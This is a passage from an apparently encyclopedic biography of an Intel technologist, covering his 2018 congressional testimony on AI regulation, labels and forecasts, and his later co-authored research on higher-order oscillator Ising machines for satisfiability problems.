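Something similar can happen with AI. Isbell pointed out that spammers learn a filter's rules and change their messages to get past it, so publishing those rules would help them. But neither case is much like that of a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know why. Khosrowshahi's point is a good reason to think about who receives the information, but a weak reason to withhold it from the people a decision affects.

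### Labels and self-regulation

Etzioni thought AI as a whole was too vague and fast-moving to regulate, because nobody can say exactly where ordinary software stops and AI begins. He wanted Congress to regulate particular applications, such as self-driving cars and talking toys. The clearest disagreement at the hearing was over labels. Etzioni joked that Intel had put "Intel Inside" stickers on computers and now there should be "AI inside". He wanted AI systems, including bots, to have to identify themselves as AI.

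Khosrowshahi objected that labels could have unintended consequences. He said California, where he lived, required so many cancer warnings on food and buildings that they were "becoming uninformative", and gave coffee and asparagus as examples. California exempted coffee from the warnings in 2019.

This is a good objection to putting a sticker on every product that contains AI. A label on a robot vacuum cleaner would give the buyer very little information, and nearly every device might soon have one. The objection is weaker against labels on bots. People reading messages online often cannot tell whether a person wrote them, and may trust them less if they learn that a program did. A label gives these readers information they can use, while a cancer warning on every building does not help anyone choose between buildings.

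He also asked whether people would prefer a labeled product that performed worse or an unlabeled one that performed better. He borrowed this from Etzioni's example of the two diagnostic systems, but the example doesn't fit because making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy, while labeling it does not change how it works.

Etzioni's plan to regulate applications suited the AI of 2018, when most systems did one job, so a car regulator could deal with cars and a toy regulator with toys. The plan is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which companies build into thousands of products. A flaw in one model can appear in every product that uses it, and no single product regulator is responsible for the model itself.

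Khosrowshahi told the subcommittee that "we are self-regulating". He said that the field's leaders wanted to do good and that the most recent big machine-learning conference had held workshops on transparency, bias and diversity, which he had not seen in the previous ten years. The workshops are evidence that researchers were interested in these issues, but a workshop cannot make a company fix a harmful product, and he did not describe anything that could. He conceded that self-regulation would not solve every problem and that some might need legislation. He said Intel thought laws should set out principles rather than require particular technologies.

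### Loss of control and the forecasts

Khosrowshahi and Intel covered bias, jobs, privacy and security, but not the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. Nobody asked him, so the testimony does not show what he thought about it. The other witnesses mostly treated it as science fiction. Etzioni wrote that superintelligence was "over-hyped", though he still wanted every AI system to have an off switch.

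One reason for the lack of concern was that the witnesses thought humanlike AI was decades away. Representative Thomas Massie asked how long it would take a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person or program and tries to tell which it is. Khosrowshahi said "twenty-plus" years, which would mean 2038 at the earliest. Buck said decades. Etzioni warned that the test mostly measures human gullibility and that machines would pass it much sooner, but he expected true human-level intelligence to take at least 20 to 25 years.

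Etzioni was right about the test. In 2025, only seven years after the hearing, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time. The chats were short, and the program did much worse without the persona, but this was a fair version of the test Massie had described.

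If Khosrowshahi meant human-level intelligence, his deadline has not passed, but progress has been much faster than the witnesses expected. Etzioni had said that a system that could handle many tasks without being retrained for each one would be a major breakthrough. By 2026 a single model could hold a conversation, write software and do research-level mathematics.

Khosrowshahi was more confident that neural networks would be replaced. "I guarantee it's going to be something different" in five years, he said, even though he was the technology chief of a group building chips for neural networks. Five years later, in February 2023, the best-known AI system was ChatGPT, which was a neural network. The leading models of 2026 are also neural networks.

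He would have been closer to right if he had meant the type of network. In 2018 most image systems used convolutional networks, and many language systems used recurrent networks, which process words in order. By 2023 transformers, which compare all the words in a passage with each other, had largely replaced recurrent networks for language. But Google researchers had already published the transformer in June 2017, eight months before the hearing. It also learns its weights by backpropagation, like the older networks.

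The forecast was part of Khosrowshahi's answer about how government agencies should adopt AI. He advised them to concentrate on what would stay the same: they would have data, build a model of it, and use the model to make inferences. How far they should rely on those inferences would depend on how good the model was. That description still fits the AI systems of 2026.

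## Research on oscillator computing and later roles

By December 2022 Khosrowshahi was working on computers made of coupled oscillators, circuits whose voltages rise and fall regularly and influence one another. *Efficient Optimization with Higher-Order Ising Machines* (Bybee, Kleyko and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a computer for problems with an enormous number of possible answers. Khosrowshahi was the fourth of six authors.

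The paper lists him at the Redwood Center at Berkeley and at Components Research, the Intel group in Hillsboro, Oregon, that studies future transistors and other devices. So he seems to have stayed at Intel for almost three years after it canceled the Nervana chips, while Rao left within weeks. The final version, by Bybee, Kleyko and colleagues, came out in *Nature Communications* on September 27, 2023, with the same affiliations. Authors often list the place where they did the work, so he may have left Intel by then. Neither version gives his job title, and it is unclear when he stopped being chief technology officer or what he has done since 2023.

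Three of the paper's six authors had Intel affiliations, and Intel gave a research grant to the first author, Connor Bybee, who was at the Redwood Center. According to the author statement, Bybee developed the mathematical formulation and ran the simulations, and all six authors helped shape the ideas. Bybee, Denis Kleyko and Friedrich Sommer wrote the paper with comments from the others. The paper is therefore good evidence of what interested Khosrowshahi, but the results are mostly Bybee's.

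### Turning a problem into energy

An Ising machine is hardware that solves an optimization problem by letting a network of two-state variables settle into a low-energy state. It is named after the Ising model, a physics model of magnets. Each variable, called a spin, is either +1 or −1, and the energy depends on the combination of spin values. The user sets the connections between spins so that the best answer has the lowest energy.

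The approach is meant for problems with many yes-or-no choices. Just 250 such choices have about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ combinations, too many to try one by one.

Let +1 mean true and −1 mean false. Bybee and colleagues give each constraint h its own energy:

Eₕ(s) = Σ_c Πᵢ (1 + cᵢsᵢ)/2

The sum runs over every combination c that breaks the constraint. The factor (1 + cᵢsᵢ)/2 is 1 if spin i matches its value in c and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only when every spin matches, so the energy is 1 when the constraint is broken and 0 when it is satisfied.

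Take the constraint "A or B or not C". The only way to break it is for A and B to be false and C true, so its energy has a single term:

(1 − A)/2 × (1 − B)/2 × (1 + C)/2

If A = −1, B = −1 and C = +1, each factor is 1, so the energy is 1. If A changes to +1, the first factor becomes 0 and so does the energy.

The total energy is the sum over all the constraints. The user can give some constraints more weight, but if every weight is 1, the total is the number of broken constraints. An energy of zero means the machine has found a complete solution.

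### The exclusive-or example

Multiplying out the energy of "A or B or not C" produces a term with all three variables, A × B × C. Most Ising machines cannot handle such a term because their connections join spins only in pairs. A higher-order machine has connections that join three or more spins.

Bybee and colleagues show the difference with the exclusive-or gate, a basic circuit whose output is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With inputs s₁ and s₂ and output s₃, the correct combinations are:

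| s₁ | s₂ | Correct s₃ | s₁ × s₂ × s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1 |
| false | true | true | (−1) × 1 × 1 = −1 |
| true | false | true | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |
| true | true | false | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 |

The product is always −1 when the output is correct. Changing the output to the wrong value makes it +1. The general formula, which has four terms here, therefore simplifies to:

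E = (1 + s₁s₂s₃)/2

This is 0 for the four correct combinations and 1 for the four wrong ones, and it needs only one three-way interaction.

Pairwise interactions among the same three spins cannot do this. Any two of the spins take all four possible combinations once each in the correct rows and once each in the wrong rows. Any energy built from pairs therefore has the same average over both sets, so it cannot be lower for all the correct rows than for the wrong ones.

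The usual solution, called quadratization, is to add a variable. For exclusive-or, the extra variable a can record whether both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, inputs x₁ and x₂ and output z, a suitable energy is:

(x₁ + x₂ − z − 2a)²

If both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0 and a is 1, which gives an energy of (1 + 1 − 0 − 2)² = 0. If the output is 1 instead, the energy is 1 whether a is 0 or 1. Multiplying out the square gives six pairwise interactions and four biases, which are terms with a single variable. Bybee and colleagues' pairwise version also has six interactions and four biases, while the higher-order version has one interaction and no extra variable.

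### Savings on larger problems

One extra variable hardly matters, but a large problem may need thousands. The group measured the effect of these extra variables on satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every constraint in a list. Each constraint, such as "A or B or not C", is called a clause. Engineers use satisfiability programs to check chip designs, among other things.

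The hardest random problems have a particular ratio of clauses to variables, which rises steeply with the length of the clauses. A pairwise machine needs at least one extra variable for each three-variable clause. Longer clauses cost more, since the group's method first splits them into three-variable clauses. It turns a seven-variable clause into six short ones with five new variables, and then each of the six needs another, for a total of 11. These are the totals when quadratization adds as few variables as possible:

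| Variables per clause | Clauses per original variable | Pairwise machine's variables per original variable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.267 | about 5 |
| 5 | 21.117 | about 107 |
| 7 | 87.79 | about 967 |

Bybee and colleagues conclude that pairwise machines need three orders of magnitude more variables, which is true for seven-variable clauses. For three-variable clauses, which account for most of their tests, pairwise machines need closer to five times as many. This difference grows if the designer adds more variables to widen the energy gap between right and wrong answers, as they also tried.

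The saving in connections is smaller, about tenfold at most. A three-variable clause needs six connections on a higher-order machine and at least 12 on a pairwise one. Pairwise machines also have to set the strength of each connection more precisely, with up to six bits instead of one, which is hard to do in analog hardware.

### How the oscillators compute

In Bybee and colleagues' design each spin is an oscillator, and its value depends on its phase, or timing. An oscillator in step with a reference signal means +1, and one that is half a cycle behind means −1. They describe each oscillator with a complex number zᵢ, whose size is the strength of the oscillation and whose angle is the phase. It changes according to:

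dzᵢ/dt = f(zᵢ) − r ∂E/∂zᵢ + q(t) z̄ᵢ

The first term keeps the oscillator running at a steady strength. The second pushes it in the direction that lowers the energy, and r sets how hard it pushes. In the exclusive-or gate, the push on the output is proportional to −s₁s₂. If the inputs are +1 and −1, the push is positive and moves the output toward +1, which is correct. If the inputs are the same, it moves the output toward −1. The same rule also works backward, finding a missing input from the output and the other input.

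The third term pushes the oscillator toward one of the two phases. If zᵢ = a + ib, its conjugate z̄ᵢ is a − ib, so adding it makes a grow and b shrink until the phase is close to 0 or half a cycle. In a circuit, a signal at twice the oscillator's frequency has this effect. Its strength, q, rises steadily from zero during the run. Early on, an oscillator can have a phase between the two, so the network can move among possible answers before it settles on one.

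Some earlier models of oscillator machines tracked only the phase of each oscillation. Bybee and colleagues also let its strength vary, as it does in real circuits, and got much better solutions in their simulations.

### Results of the simulations

The group used problems from a public collection, with three variables per clause and 20, 50, 100 or 250 variables in total. They ran 16 problems of each size, 64 times each, from random starting points. They tuned the higher-order and pairwise machines separately, which makes the comparison fairer.

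The higher-order machine reached lower energies at every problem size. The difference was small with 20 variables but grew with problem size, and on large problems the machine satisfied about 0.75 percentage points more of the clauses. In a 250-variable problem, which has nearly 1,070 clauses, that is about eight more clauses, a large difference when the goal is to satisfy all of them. The higher-order machine completely solved some of the 250-variable problems, and Bybee and colleagues believe it was the first Ising machine to do so.

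It was also fast, satisfying over 95% of the clauses in less than one cycle of the oscillators. But random guessing already satisfies 87.5%, because only one of the eight combinations of values for a clause's three variables breaks the clause. At 95%, a 250-variable problem still has about 53 broken clauses. Slower runs gave better answers.

The evidence on longer clauses is thinner, with only one five-variable problem and one seven-variable problem tested. Solving them directly satisfied a larger share of clauses than first splitting their clauses into three-variable ones. The group could not run the pairwise machine on either problem because quadratization added too many variables.

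Bybee and colleagues simulated their oscillators and did not build a chip. They measured speed in oscillator cycles, so the results do not show how much time or energy a real machine would need. They argued that existing analog circuits can multiply oscillator voltages, which higher-order interactions require. But their simulated oscillators all had exactly the same natural frequency, while real ones differ slightly.

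They also compared their machine mainly with other Ising machines. Ordinary software solves 250-variable problems of this kind quickly on a laptop, so a useful chip would have to do well on much larger ones.

### Later work on higher-order machines

Researchers were still developing higher-order machines in 2025 and 2026, but had not settled how best to build them from oscillators. In *General Oscillator-Based Ising Machine Models with Phase-Amplitude Dynamics and Polynomial Interactions*, Sun, Burns and Huang (2025) found a flaw in an earlier model that uses the same oscillator equations as Bybee's. The earlier model's energy is generally a complex number, so it cannot be ranked as high or low. For example, multiplying three oscillators of strength 1 that are each a twelfth of a cycle from the reference gives the imaginary number i. The energy also did not fall steadily in their simulations.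 They rewrote the energy so that it is always a real number and proved that, without noise, it never rises.

Their model solved more of the 1,700 problems they tried, and they had much less success with the older model than Bybee and colleagues reported. They said the older model performed about as well as a variant of their own model, which solved 2% of the 100-variable problems and none of the 150-variable ones, even with 100 attempts at each. Different settings may explain the gap. Bybee and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can check the 250-variable result.

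Prova, Cilasun and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards higher order oscillatory Ising machines* that most oscillator machines still handle only interactions between pairs of oscillators, because it is difficult to get the reference signal to every connection. In the exclusive-or gate, three false values are correct and three true values are wrong, but the three oscillators move together in both cases, so a circuit needs the reference signal to distinguish them. An interaction among four spins does not require the reference signal, because reversing all four leaves their product unchanged.

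Prova and colleagues therefore designed a four-way connection, which can also handle a three-variable clause by using a dummy variable. Their layout for 50 spins took up 67.6% less chip area than a layout with reference wiring. In software simulations, their machine needed about 4.3 times fewer steps than a pairwise machine on 20-variable problems and six times fewer on 50-variable ones. They did not test a finished chip, and their simulations left out electrical noise.

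Engineers have had more success with other hardware. In *All-to-all reconfigurability with sparse and higher-order Ising machines* (2024), Nikhar, Kannan and colleagues used a programmable digital chip to work on satisfiability problems made of exclusive-or constraints. They represented spins with randomly fluctuating bits instead of oscillators.

Delacour, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI*, cite Bybee's paper as an example of higher-order work and describe two limits on Ising machines in general. Many machines that rely on natural physical behavior, including oscillator machines, are not guaranteed to find the best answer. They can stop at one that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Large problems also don't fit on one chip. Engineers can divide them into parts and solve each in turn,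 but the parts share constraints, so a good answer to one part may worsen the answer to another.
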